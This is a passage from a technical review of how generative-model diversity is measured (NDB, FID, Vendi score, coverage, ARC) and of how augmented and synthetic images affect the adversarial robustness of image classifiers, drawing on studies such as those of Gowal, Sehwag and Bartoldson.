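The JSD is 0 if every bin has the same share in both sets and ln 2, about 0.69, if the two sets have no bin in common. A generator that fills only one of ten equally common bins scores 0.53. Richardson and Weiss demonstrate both measures on handwritten digits in *gans n gmms*, the code they released with their paper. An untouched sample of real digits had no differing bins and a JSD of 0.0014. After they removed every 9 from it, 11 bins differed and the JSD was 0.016. Neither measure detects a lack of variety within a bin. A generator that produced a single image for each bin and repeated it in the right proportions would get a perfect NDB and JSD.

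### FID and the Vendi score

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is the most widely used measure of generated images. It describes each image by a list of numbers from Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and treats the real and the generated lists as two Gaussian distributions. With means μ and covariances Σ, the distance is

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

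A lower Fréchet distance is better, but a high one does not show whether the problem is fidelity or diversity. A low one requires only that the means and covariances match. For points on a line, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. The real points 0 to 9 have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 2.87. A generator that produced only 1.63 and 7.37, equally often, would match both and score 0, even though its coverage would be 0.4.

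Vashist and colleagues found that 10,000 real ImageNet images, less than 1% of the training set, have an FID of 4.13 against the full set, and that 50,000 have an FID of 0.85, which would normally be considered excellent. This shows that a set can get a good FID with few distinct images. It does not show that FID overlooks missing kinds of image, because a random sample has fewer images but is not skewed toward particular kinds. Another of their examples is more relevant to diversity. BigGAN, an older generator, has a better FID than a newer one (6.67 against 8.11), although the newer one's images look more varied.

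The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, needs no real data. This makes it the only measure here that a developer with nothing but a trained model could compute. It starts from a table *S* of the similarities between all pairs of *n* samples, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If λ₁ to λₙ are the eigenvalues of *S*/*n*, then

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

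The result is an effective number of different samples. It is 1 if all *n* samples are identical, *n* if all are unrelated, and 2 if the set contains equal numbers of copies of two unrelated images. The calculation does not compare the samples with real data, so random static gets a high score.

The Vendi score can also miss the kind of sameness that limited robustness in the Gaussian model. In that model, averaging 60,000 samples whose errors had a correlation of 0.1 was only about as accurate as averaging 10 independent ones. With that correlation as the similarity, their Vendi score is about 27,600. The score is high because most of each sample's error is independent of the others, but averaging cannot remove the small part that all of them share.

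A diversity measure should not change when every generated image is copied ten times. Of the six measures, coverage, JSD, FID and the Vendi score stay the same. NDB tends to rise, because the copies inflate the sample size in its significance test. Recall collapses if *k* is below 10, because each image's *k* nearest neighbours are then its own copies, so its neighbourhood has a radius of zero.

### The network behind the distances

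All of these measures depend on how one compares two images. Richardson and Weiss compare pixel values directly for NDB, which is simple but can mislead. Shifting a picture by one pixel can change its pixel values greatly, although a person would see no difference. Pixel comparisons can also miss differences that a person would see. The blurred images of Gowal and colleagues come from Gaussians with the same means and covariances as the real pixels, so a Fréchet distance computed on pixels would give them an almost perfect score.

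Most researchers therefore compare features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image in one of its later layers. The network is usually trained on ImageNet, and its features can be a poor description of anything other than everyday photographs. Naeem and colleagues tested this on recordings of spoken digits, converted into images called spectrograms. The generated recordings were of modest quality but included many different digits. Their coverage was 0.020 with ImageNet features and 0.653 with features from an untrained network with random weights. Naeem and colleagues consider the second figure more sensible, although there is no correct value to check it against.

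The medical images that motivate data-free training, such as tissue samples and organ scans, also differ greatly from everyday photographs, so a low diversity score could reflect the feature network rather than the images. Lee and colleagues report diversity scores for CIFAR-10 and SVHN but not for their medical collections, so there is no direct evidence that limited diversity reduces the student's robustness on medical images.

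Low coverage is harder to interpret when images are made by model inversion. Lee and colleagues note that people can hardly recognise what their inverted images show, and that recognisable images are not necessarily better training data. A feature network trained on photographs may place inverted images far from every real one. This would be like generating the points 20 to 29 on the line when the real data are 0 to 9. The generated points vary exactly as much as the real ones, but coverage is 0. Low coverage can therefore result from a distribution gap alone, which Lee and colleagues treat as a separate problem from limited diversity. They do not say which network supplied the features for their scores.

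Feature-based measures can also overrate unnatural images. *PRISM* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies data-free distillation, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher without real data. It describes the images from one inversion method, NAYER, as homogeneous and low in information. Yet their precision, the share of generated images that lie in the neighbourhood of a real one, was 96.7%, compared with 81.6% for the photorealistic images from the paper's own method. This is probably because inversion adjusts an image until its features inside the teacher resemble those of real data, whether or not the image itself does. NAYER's recall was much lower, at 51.2%, which fits the description of its images as homogeneous.

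### Recent criticism

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six measures of diversity on simple artificial distributions for which they knew how a sound measure should behave. No measure met more than 13 of the 30 pass-or-fail criteria. Coverage met 13 and recall met 9. None reliably detected a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical, because the identical dimensions dominate the distance. Medical images that differ only in one small sign of disease could pose the same problem. The scores also varied with dataset size, in many cases even at around 10,000 samples.

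Räisä and colleagues conclude that no current measure can show whether a synthetic set is good in absolute terms, and that comparisons between sets need care. Their artificial tests may not carry over to photographs, but they argue that a measure that fails in many simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. They accept that an imperfect measure can be useful. A fair comparison of coverage needs sets of equal size and similar fidelity, the same *k* and the same feature network.

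Vashist and colleagues object to using neighbourhoods at all, because a point counts as inside one even if it lies far from any real data. They drew two clearly different pentagons of points for which recall and coverage are both 1 and the Fréchet distance is 0. They also distorted 5,000 web images until the damage was clearly visible, and coverage never fell below 0.99. This result is a bigger problem for measures of fidelity than for coverage, because a set with a slightly distorted copy of every image still contains most of the variety.

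*Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a more robust version of coverage, calibrated to make the scores easier to interpret. ARC instead scores how well a classifier can tell generated images from real ones under attack.

Vashist and colleagues replace neighbourhoods with the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. In the example on the line, this distance is 4.41 with or without the stray point, so the outlier no longer matters. A near miss also adds less to the average than a distant one. But the distance shrinks as the generated set grows. With real ImageNet images in place of generated ones, it fell from 10.57 for 10,000 images to 9.56 for 50,000. They regard this as an advantage because a denser set represents the real data better. It is a drawback for studying whether diversity or the number of images makes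 a model robust, because the measure combines the two.

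## Whether different samples help more than more samples

According to the diversity argument, extra samples improve robustness only if they differ from one another and from the existing training set. Researchers have tested this on CIFAR-10, where real images are available for comparison. Some altered the 50,000 training photographs to make them more varied, and others generated new images with models trained on those photographs. Most of these experiments date from 2021 to 2023, and researchers have since revised some of the conclusions.

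### Why altered images failed for so long

Nearly every image classifier trains on altered images. The usual method pads each photograph with four blank pixels on every side and cuts out a random 32 × 32 square, which gives 81 possible crops per photograph. In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this cropping in adversarial training. Their standard network, WRN-28-10, reached 42.27% robust accuracy when trained on unaltered photographs and 53.66% when trained on random crops. (These figures, and those of Gowal and colleagues below, come from AutoAttack plus one further attack.) Both runs used the same number of photographs, so more varied versions of the same images help.

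Mixup, CutMix and Cutout, which blanks out a random patch, all improve ordinary training considerably, but several groups found that in adversarial training they did no better than random crops if training stopped at peak robust accuracy. They did reduce robust overfitting. With Mixup, robust accuracy stopped falling late in training, but it also peaked at a lower level.

Rebuffi and colleagues used this stability to gain robustness by averaging the network's weights. After each training step, they set the average to 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current weights. They tested the averaged network, whose weights cover roughly the last 1,000 steps, or about ten passes over the data. Averaging raised robust accuracy with random crops only slightly, from 53.66% to 54.44%, but CutMix with averaging reached 57.50%. Mixup with averaging gained just 0.91 points over crops. In their largest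 network, CutMix raised robust accuracy from 57.17% to 60.07%.

Their explanation involves variety among networks as well as among images. They compared three snapshots from a single CutMix run that had about the same robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, each snapshot failed on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly. Averaging the weights works somewhat like a vote among such snapshots. With crops alone, the later snapshots are less robust, so the average includes worse networks.

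How the samples differed also mattered. Cutout and CutMix worked best with patches 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of the image, while Mixup worked best when each blend stayed close to one of its two source images. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that alterations must preserve small-scale features such as edges and textures, which blending tends to destroy and pasting leaves mostly intact.

*Rethinking data augmentation for adversarial robustness* (2023) later tested five augmentation methods and found that newer methods improved robustness only when combined with classical alterations such as flips and rotations, and reduced it when used alone.

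### Diversity at equal hardness

Altering images makes them more varied, but it also makes them harder to classify. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, separated the two effects. They measured hardness with a reference network that they had trained adversarially on unaltered images:

$$\text{hardness} = \frac{\text{robust accuracy on the original test images}}{\text{robust accuracy on the altered test images}}$$

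If the reference network has 40% robust accuracy on the original images and 32% on rotated versions, the rotation has a hardness of 1.25. Moderate hardness improved robustness but somewhat reduced clean accuracy, and too much hardness reduced both.

Li and Spratling then varied diversity while keeping average hardness roughly constant. In one experiment, they applied a randomly chosen transformation to each image and enlarged the pool of transformations from none to ten. Robust accuracy at the end of training rose with the size of the pool, as did clean accuracy. In another, cutting a patch from random places gave clearly better results than cutting it from the same place throughout training, at almost every level of hardness. Varying the strength of a transformation around a fixed average had less effect. It improved robustness for rotation and for the fixed versions of cutting and cropping,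 but made no significant difference for the other transformations.

These are the cleanest tests of diversity on real images, because the photographs, the amount of training and the hardness all stay nearly the same. But they don't fully separate diversity from number, because the number of distinct inputs grows with their variety. With one fixed transformation, the network sees the same one or two altered copies of each photograph in every pass, while with ten it sees at least ten. *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), which studied ordinary training, found that any useful augmentation had to increase the number of distinct training examples.

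Much of the benefit comes from reducing robust overfitting. Li and Spratling designed IDBH, a combined scheme with high diversity and carefully adjusted hardness. On a small network, it raised robust accuracy at the end of training by 7.53 points, from 42.46% to 49.99%. But ordinary training reaches 48.21% if stopped at its peak, and the peak with IDBH was 50.74%, a gain of 2.53 points without weight averaging. On SVHN, the peak rose by 7.08 points. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) later confirmed that IDBH improves robustness in a different training recipe.

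In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have very few images. All seven augmentation methods they tried improved robustness. When they restricted RandAugment, one of the seven, to a single transformation, only contrast changes still helped, and some transformations were clearly harmful. They attribute the difference to diversity. This is weaker evidence than Li and Spratling's, because the individual transformations also differ in how hard they make the images.

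*AROID* (Li, Qiu and Spratling, 2023) trains a second network to choose alterations for each image. The training rewards alterations that make the image easier to attack, but penalises moving it too far from the original data or relying too heavily on a few alterations. On WRN-34-10, a network of similar width to WRN-28-10, robust accuracy was 52.26% with crops, 53.38% with CutMix, 55.29% with IDBH and 55.91% with AROID. These results support combining diversity with balanced hardness, but do not show how much diversity contributes.

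### When variety takes images too far from real ones

Alterations can also increase the distribution gap. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022), in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*, described the trade-off with a bound from the theory of learning across different distributions:

$$\text{error}_{\text{test}} \;\le\; \text{error}_{\text{altered}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \lambda$$

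Here *d* is the distance between the distributions of altered and real images, and λ is the lowest total error a single network of the chosen kind could reach on both. More varied training images can lower the first term by reducing overfitting, but they often raise *d*. A larger network can lower λ. Because this is an upper bound, it does not show how much each term matters in practice.

Addepalli and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a mix of colour and shape changes that a search algorithm had selected for ordinary training. It lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11% on ResNet-18, a small network, and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WRN-34-10. They measured robust accuracy with an attack called GAMA, whose results on CIFAR-10 were within about half a point of AutoAttack's. By contrast, Li and colleagues found that AutoAugment raised robust accuracy on WRN-34-10 from 52.26% to 54.60%. A likely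 reason is that Addepalli and colleagues started from a stronger recipe, which already included weight averaging and other protection against overfitting. AutoAugment would then have had less overfitting to prevent, while the gap between the augmented and original data distributions still did harm.

The DAJAT method trains a network on both simple crops and AutoAugment images. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale internal values using averages collected during training and learned scaling weights. DAJAT keeps one set of these averages and weights for crops and another for AutoAugment images, and uses only the crop set at test time. With one crop and three AutoAugment versions of each photograph, robust accuracy was 51.81% with separate sets and 43.57% with a shared one. The images were equally varied in both cases, so the difference of more than eight points came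 from how well the network handled the distribution gap between crops and AutoAugment images.

It is less clear how much the variety in DAJAT adds, because Addepalli and colleagues report two comparisons that disagree on robustness. In the first, every photograph appeared in two versions per training step. Two crops gave 49.88% robust accuracy, two AutoAugment versions gave 49.71%, and one of each gave 51.27%, which suggests that diversity helps when the number of images is fixed. Elsewhere in the same paper, two crops gave 51.30% and one of each gave 51.23%, so there was no gain in robustness. The benefit for clean accuracy is more consistent, at 1.7 points in the first comparison and 1.3 in the second.

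DAJAT with two AutoAugment versions had almost the same robust accuracy on ResNet-18 as a strong baseline with longer training (51.48% against 51.45%), but its clean accuracy was four points higher. Its largest gain in robustness was on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where robust accuracy rose from 57.40% to 62.31%. Addepalli and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps most when there is little training data relative to the difficulty of the task.

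### New images from five generators

To test whether altered or generated images complement the training set, Gowal and colleagues pooled 10,000 of them with 10,000 training images and the 10,000 test images. They then used Inception-v3 features to find each altered or generated image's nearest neighbour in the pool. If these images came from the real distribution without copying the training set, about a third of the neighbours would come from each group.

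They also drew a million images from each of five generators trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images: VDVAE, a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images; BigGAN and StyleGAN2, which are GANs; DDPM, an early diffusion model; and the Gaussian fit, which produces the blurry images described earlier. They trained BigGAN and the Gaussian fit themselves and used published versions of the other three. They mixed each set with real images in the proportion that worked best and trained WRN-28-10 on the result. Without generated images, WRN-28-10 had a robust accuracy of 54.44%.

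| Source of the images | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to their own set | Test images reached | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 90.3% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 45.6% | 7.71 | not listed |
| Gaussian fit | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | 12.2% | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 12.0% | 12.1% | 75.9% | 33.8% | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 15.0% | 14.8% | 70.2% | 39.1% | 13.78 | 55.99% |
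| StyleGAN2 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 44.7% | 48.3% | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 29.3% | 29.2% | 41.5% | 49.1% | 3.15 | 60.73% |

"Test images reached" is the share of test images that are the closest test image to at least one image in the set. Gowal and colleagues call this coverage, but it does not use neighbourhoods. The share is 52.3% for real training images.

About 90% of the Mixup images are closest to a training image, which fits the idea that blends add little new. This figure is probably too high, because Gowal and colleagues seem to have compared the blends with the same training images they were made from. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of this work, they used a different feature network and also included real photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images. There, the share closest to a training image was 96% for Mixup, 84% for CutMix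 and 30% for the extra photographs.

Among the five generators, robust accuracy rises with the share of test images reached. Fidelity also improves, however, so we can't tell from the ranking alone whether diversity is the cause. For example, the Gaussian images are nearly always closest to one another because they are so blurry, even though their pixel values vary widely. A large improvement in FID doesn't guarantee much robustness either. FID falls from 118 for the Gaussian fit to 14 for BigGAN, but robust accuracy rises by only 0.62 points. For comparison, ten repeated runs without generated images varied by about 0.39 points.

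The ranking is also harder to interpret because the images were not all selected the same way. For BigGAN and VDVAE, Gowal and colleagues drew five million images and kept the 100,000 per class that an ordinary classifier scored highest. They did not filter the Gaussian or DDPM images this way. The filter probably removes unusual images, so it may explain part of the low diversity of the BigGAN and VDVAE images.

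The comparison between StyleGAN2 and DDPM comes closest to holding fidelity constant. StyleGAN2 has the better FID, yet training on its images gave 2.56 points less robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues point out that StyleGAN2 images are slightly more often closest to a training image than to a test image, which suggests some memorisation. But the two generators differ by less than one percentage point in the share of test images reached, which is little to explain the gap in robustness. The test is also poor at detecting copies, because it includes only a fifth of the training images. The result shows that FID is an unreliable guide to how useful generated images are, but it does not show that diversity explains the difference.

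Later work confirmed that images from diffusion models are especially useful for adversarial training. Huang and colleagues also found that using a diffusion model's internal features as an extra training signal improved robustness further, even when training also used images generated by the model.

### Why blurred images can help

The Gaussian images improved robustness despite having by far the worst FID. Gowal and colleagues explain this with conditions under which training on generated images would work as well as training on the real distribution. For a network of unlimited capacity, three conditions are enough:

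1. The classifier that labels the generated images is right about every realistic image.
2. The generator never produces an adversarial example for that classifier, meaning an image within the perturbation budget of a realistic one that gets a different label.
3. The generator has some chance of producing an image in every region of realistic images, however small the region.

The proof assumes a network of unlimited capacity, which can reach zero loss on all generated images and on everything within the perturbation budget around them, because no labels conflict. Since the generated images reach every region of realistic images, the loss there must be zero too. Unrealistic images don't change this result, however many the generator produces, because the network can fit them as well.

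The third condition is very weak. A generator of random static satisfies it because it has some chance of producing any image, but it would take impractically long to produce a picture of a horse. For a network of limited capacity, Gowal and colleagues replace the last two conditions with a much stricter one, that the generated and real distributions must be the same.

In practice, generated images can improve robustness even when their labels are far from perfect. WRN-28-10 reached 58.15% robust accuracy when trained with DDPM images labelled by a classifier with 74.47% accuracy, compared with 54.44% without generated images.

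To test coverage, Gowal and colleagues needed to know the true distribution, so they treated BigGAN images as real ones. In every training set, 99% of the images came from the Gaussian fit and 1% from BigGAN. The number of classes represented in the BigGAN images increased one at a time from zero to ten. They tested on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images.

Robust accuracy rose as more classes appeared, but far more for large networks than for small ones. With all ten classes, the largest network, WRN-70-16, was 17.37 points ahead of ResNet-18. A related experiment instead increased the overall share of BigGAN images. As the training distribution approached the test distribution, the differences between networks shrank, and all could reach near-zero robust error. Large networks can thus learn from a few good images among many blurred ones, while small networks need mostly realistic training images.

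The class-by-class experiment separates the effect of coverage from those of fidelity and the number of images better than the comparison of generators does, because the share of realistic images stayed at 1%. But it tests only the effect of missing entire classes, not the effect of limited variety within classes.

Model capacity also mattered on ImageNet. Adding five million diffusion images raised ResNet-152's robust accuracy from 44.44% to 45.30%, but raised the smaller ResNet-50's only from 42.57% to 42.75%.

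### A million generated images against 50,000 photographs

Gowal and colleagues also trained networks on generated images alone and varied the number of images. More images generally improved robustness, whether they came from BigGAN or DDPM, but the source mattered more than a twentyfold difference in number. WRN-28-10 reached a robust accuracy of 43.34% on real test images when trained on a million BigGAN images, about 11 points lower than when trained on the 50,000 training photographs. With a million DDPM images, it reached 58.43%, four points higher than with the photographs.

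The BigGAN network did learn its training data, reaching about 95% robust accuracy on unseen BigGAN images, compared with about 64% for the DDPM network on unseen DDPM images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN images are easy to classify robustly because they lack diversity. Low fidelity is a less obvious explanation, because BigGAN slightly outscores DDPM on the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier recognises the images confidently and they span many classes. The filter may again be partly responsible, since it kept the images that were easiest to recognise. In either case, the network gained little robustness on real photographs from a very large set of recognisable images.

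CutMix offers another way to compare altered copies with new images. On WRN-28-10, it added three points to the robust accuracy of a network trained only on the original photographs. In their earlier version, Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with other sources of data:

| Training data | WRN-28-10, crops | WRN-28-10, CutMix | WRN-70-16, crops | WRN-70-16, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 photographs | 54.44% | 57.50% | 57.17% | 60.07% |
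| With a million DDPM images | 60.73% | 60.73% | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| With 500,000 extra photographs | 63.05% | 62.06% | 65.88% | 66.56% |

Once the training set included new images, CutMix had no effect or did harm on the smaller network and added less than a point on the larger one. Altered copies therefore seem to provide part of the benefit of new images and to be largely redundant when new images are available. The extra photographs also raised robust accuracy more than the DDPM images did, although there were only half as many.

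## How far samples from one generator can go

Training on a million BigGAN images gave less robustness than training on 50,000 photographs. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) analyses such results by splitting the robustness of a classifier trained on synthetic images into three parts. One part is a penalty that remains no matter how many images a developer draws from the generator.

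### Three parts of robustness

Sehwag and colleagues measure robustness as a distance instead of a percentage. For a classifier *h* and a distribution *D* of labelled images, it is the average distance from an image to the nearest input that *h* gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\min_{h(x')\neq y}\|x'-x\|\Big]$$

An image that *h* already misclassifies counts as zero. Now let *D* be the distribution of real images, *D̃* the generator's distribution, and *S* the training set drawn from the generator. Adding and subtracting the same terms gives

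$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)}_{\text{training robustness}} - \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)\big]}_{\text{generalisation penalty}} - \underbrace{\big[\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big]}_{\text{distribution-shift penalty}}$$

Suppose the average distance is 10 on the training images, 8 on new images from the same generator, and 5 on photographs. The classifier loses 2 because it handles its training images better than new ones, and 3 because the generator's images differ from photographs. Drawing more images brings the 10 and the 8 together but does not close the gap between 8 and 5, because every additional image comes from the same imperfect distribution. For the same reason, robustness should plateau in data-free training, where the teacher is the only source of images.

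This penalty varied widely with the generator when Gowal and colleagues trained networks on generated images alone. Networks trained on BigGAN images had robust accuracy about 52 points lower on photographs than on new generated images. The gap was only about 6 points with DDPM.

### A bound on the distribution-shift penalty

Sehwag and colleagues prove that the distribution-shift penalty cannot exceed the conditional Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions:

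$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\min_{J}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde x)\sim J}\,\|x-\tilde x\|\Big]$$

Here *J* is a way of pairing the real images of class *y* with synthetic images of the same class. The distance is the average gap within a pair under the best possible pairing. The theorem holds for every classifier, provided that each class is equally common in both distributions. Its proof is short:

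1. Pair each real image *x* with a synthetic image *x̃* of the same class, using the best pairing.
2. Take the input *x′* nearest to *x̃* that the classifier gets wrong. Because *x* and *x̃* have the same label, *x′* is also a wrong answer for *x*.
3. The distance from *x* to *x′* is at most the distance from *x* to *x̃* plus the distance from *x̃* to *x′*.
4. Averaged over all pairs, this means that robustness on real images is at most robustness on synthetic images plus the Wasserstein distance. Swapping the two distributions gives the other half of the bound.

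The Wasserstein distance does not distinguish limited diversity from low fidelity. In the earlier example, the real points are 0 to 9 on a line. A generator that produces only 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, equally often, misses half of the data, and its distance from the real points is 2.5. A generator that reproduces all ten points but shifts each by 2.5 has the same distance. The theorem therefore covers both problems but cannot show which does more harm.

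For any classifier, Sehwag and colleagues can construct a synthetic distribution whose penalty equals the bound. They leave open whether some training method does much better than the bound on average. The bound also concerns average distances, whereas robust accuracy depends on how many images have an adversarial example within a fixed budget.

Mixing in real images reduces the distance. If a share *p* of the training distribution is real, the bound falls to (1 − *p*) times its former value. Pooling 50,000 real images with ten million synthetic ones would make *p* only 0.5%, so developers give the real images extra weight. Sehwag and colleagues tried ten settings and got the best results with a weight of 40% on the real images. Too much weight probably brings back the generalisation penalty, because the network trains on the same 50,000 images repeatedly.

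### Measuring the distance with an attacker

The Wasserstein distance is hard to estimate from samples of images. As a substitute, Sehwag and colleagues train a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell synthetic images from real ones, while an attacker alters both kinds to confuse it. If the two distributions are close, a small perturbation budget is enough to make them indistinguishable. ARC adds up the discriminator's advantage over guessing across all budgets:

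$$\mathrm{ARC} = \int_0^{\infty}\Big(\text{accuracy}(\varepsilon)-\tfrac12\Big)\,d\varepsilon$$

Suppose all real images were at one point and all synthetic images at another, a distance *r* away. The discriminator would classify every image correctly until the attacker could move each point halfway, at ε = *r*/2, and would then do no better than chance. ARC would be ½ × *r*/2 = *r*/4, a quarter of the Wasserstein distance. In general, the Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC.

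A high ARC therefore proves that the distributions are far apart, but they can be far apart even when ARC is low. For example, the discriminator is not given labels, so a generator that made perfect images but swapped the labels of cats and dogs would have an ARC of zero, and a classifier trained on its images would confuse the two. Computing ARC also requires real images, so a developer who has only a trained model cannot use it.

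The attacker is essential because, without one, a ResNet-18 discriminator recognised the synthetic images of all seven generators in the next experiment with at least 98% accuracy, so its accuracy is little help in choosing the best generator.

### A million images from each of seven generators

Sehwag and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, the diffusion model DDPM and six GANs. They used no photographs in training and tested on the CIFAR-10 test set. For comparison, they also used ordinary training on the same images.

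| Generator | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy after ordinary training | FID | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 53.1% | 94.8% | 3.17 | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 45.0% | 91.2% | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 43.5% | 92.3% | 12.96 | 1.09 |
| E2GAN | 39.6% | 92.7% | 11.26 | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 33.7% | 87.4% | 4.30 | 1.30 |
| NDA | 33.4% | 84.9% | 12.61 | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 32.4% | 86.7% | 4.61 | 1.55 |

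Training on the 50,000 photographs gave 48.7% robust accuracy, so only DDPM's samples made up for the lack of real images, even with twenty times as many samples as photographs. Robust accuracy varied by 21 points depending on which of the seven generators was used, while clean accuracy after ordinary training varied by only 10.

ARC ranks all seven generators correctly. FID puts StyleGAN first and ranks DiffBigGAN, the least useful generator, ahead of WGAN-ALP and E2GAN. Labels may explain part of the mismatch between FID and usefulness. DDPM, WGAN-ALP and E2GAN produce unlabelled images, which Sehwag and colleagues labelled with a classifier 99% accurate on CIFAR-10. The other four produce images for a requested class, so an image that does not match that class is mislabelled. Sehwag and colleagues did not measure diversity separately, so their experiment shows that the source of the images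 matters a great deal but does not show why it matters.

Adding synthetic images to the photographs can even reduce robustness. WRN-34-10 reached 53.1% robust accuracy without synthetic images, 60.6% with DDPM images and 52.5% with StyleGAN images. Gowal and colleagues, who tuned the mixing proportion for each generator, gained almost four points from StyleGAN2 images, so the loss is not inevitable.

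In an appendix to the same paper, Sehwag and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 2,000 and ten million StyleGAN images. Robust accuracy kept rising over the whole range, both on new StyleGAN images and on photographs. So even with an imperfect generator, the generalisation penalty can keep shrinking for millions of images before only the distribution shift remains. To save computing time, the experiments used a PGD attack of only four steps for both training and testing, so the accuracies would be lower under AutoAttack.

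This experiment varied only the number of images. Each new image was a fresh draw from the generator, so variety grew with number, as it did when Schmidt and colleagues added photographs. The experiment therefore can't show that extra samples help only if they add diversity.

### A scaling law with a term for image quality

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how quickly the returns diminish. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and showed each image to the network about once. The images came from seven sources with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. Five of these sources were the same diffusion model, EDM, run with 5 to 20 denoising steps, where fewer steps produce worse images.

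They then fitted a formula for the loss *L* on test images under attack. With *P* weights, *n* training images and the fitted constants, it is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{P^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{n^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

A larger network reduces the first term, and each tenfold increase in the number of images reduces the second by 41%. Neither reduces the last term, which depends only on image quality. A worse FID raises the last term and shrinks the second, so adding images helps less.

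To convert the loss into robust accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line:

$$\text{robust accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

For a network with 267 million weights and 100 million images with an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.0635, 0.1088 and 0.5610. Their sum is 0.7333, which corresponds to 70.8% robust accuracy. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Training images | FID 6.79 | FID 1.65 | FID 0 |
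|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 59.0% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| 10 million | 60.8% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| 100 million | 65.0% | 70.8% | 74.3% |
| 1 billion | 67.5% | 74.1% | 78.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.0% | 78.9% | 85.0% |

According to the formula, an unlimited supply of images with an FID of 6.79 gives about as much robustness as 100 million with an FID of 1.65. Quality also matters more as the set grows. Lowering the FID from 1.65 to 0 adds one point with 5 million images and six with an unlimited number.

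These figures are predictions, and the ones for FID 0 or for more than 100 million images fall outside the range of the data used to fit the formula. The line that converts loss into accuracy is based only on the best set of images, so it may be less accurate for worse sets. The attack was 40-step PGD, which usually gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack.

### The record and the predicted plateau

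Bartoldson and colleagues used these formulas to raise the record on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to 73.71%, measured with AutoAttack. Their network had 366 million weights. It trained on 500 million synthetic images, drawn with some repetition from 300 million different ones, plus one photograph for every seven synthetic images. The synthetic images came from three generators with similar FIDs. The formula predicts 73.6% for this run if one counts repeated images as new and ignores the photographs.

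Another of their networks trained on 300 million synthetic images and no photographs. It reached 71.7%, which also beat the previous record. Synthetic images can therefore entirely replace real ones in training a robust classifier, although the generators in this case had learned from the real images.

Further gains have been slow. Bunzel reports 75.28% for the current leader on RobustBench, which is less than two points higher. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* that all the top models on that leaderboard trained on generated data.

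For a network of unlimited size and unlimited images with an FID of 0, only the constant 0.48 remains, which corresponds to 89.8% robust accuracy. This is the plateau near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predict. The exact level depends on the formula, and an alternative that allows for earlier overfitting on poor images and also fits the worst of the seven sources has a floor of 0.52, or about 87% robust accuracy on the same line.

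Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of this limit comes from the attack itself, which might change some images so much that the original label no longer fits. To check, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. If people classified all the other images correctly, average human accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. The team judged 727 of the misclassified images invalid because they showed no clear object or seemed to show one of another class. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5%.

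The close match between 89.8% and 90.5% is suggestive, but it depends on results from three people who knew the project. It also doesn't make 90% a practical goal, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

### What FID leaves open

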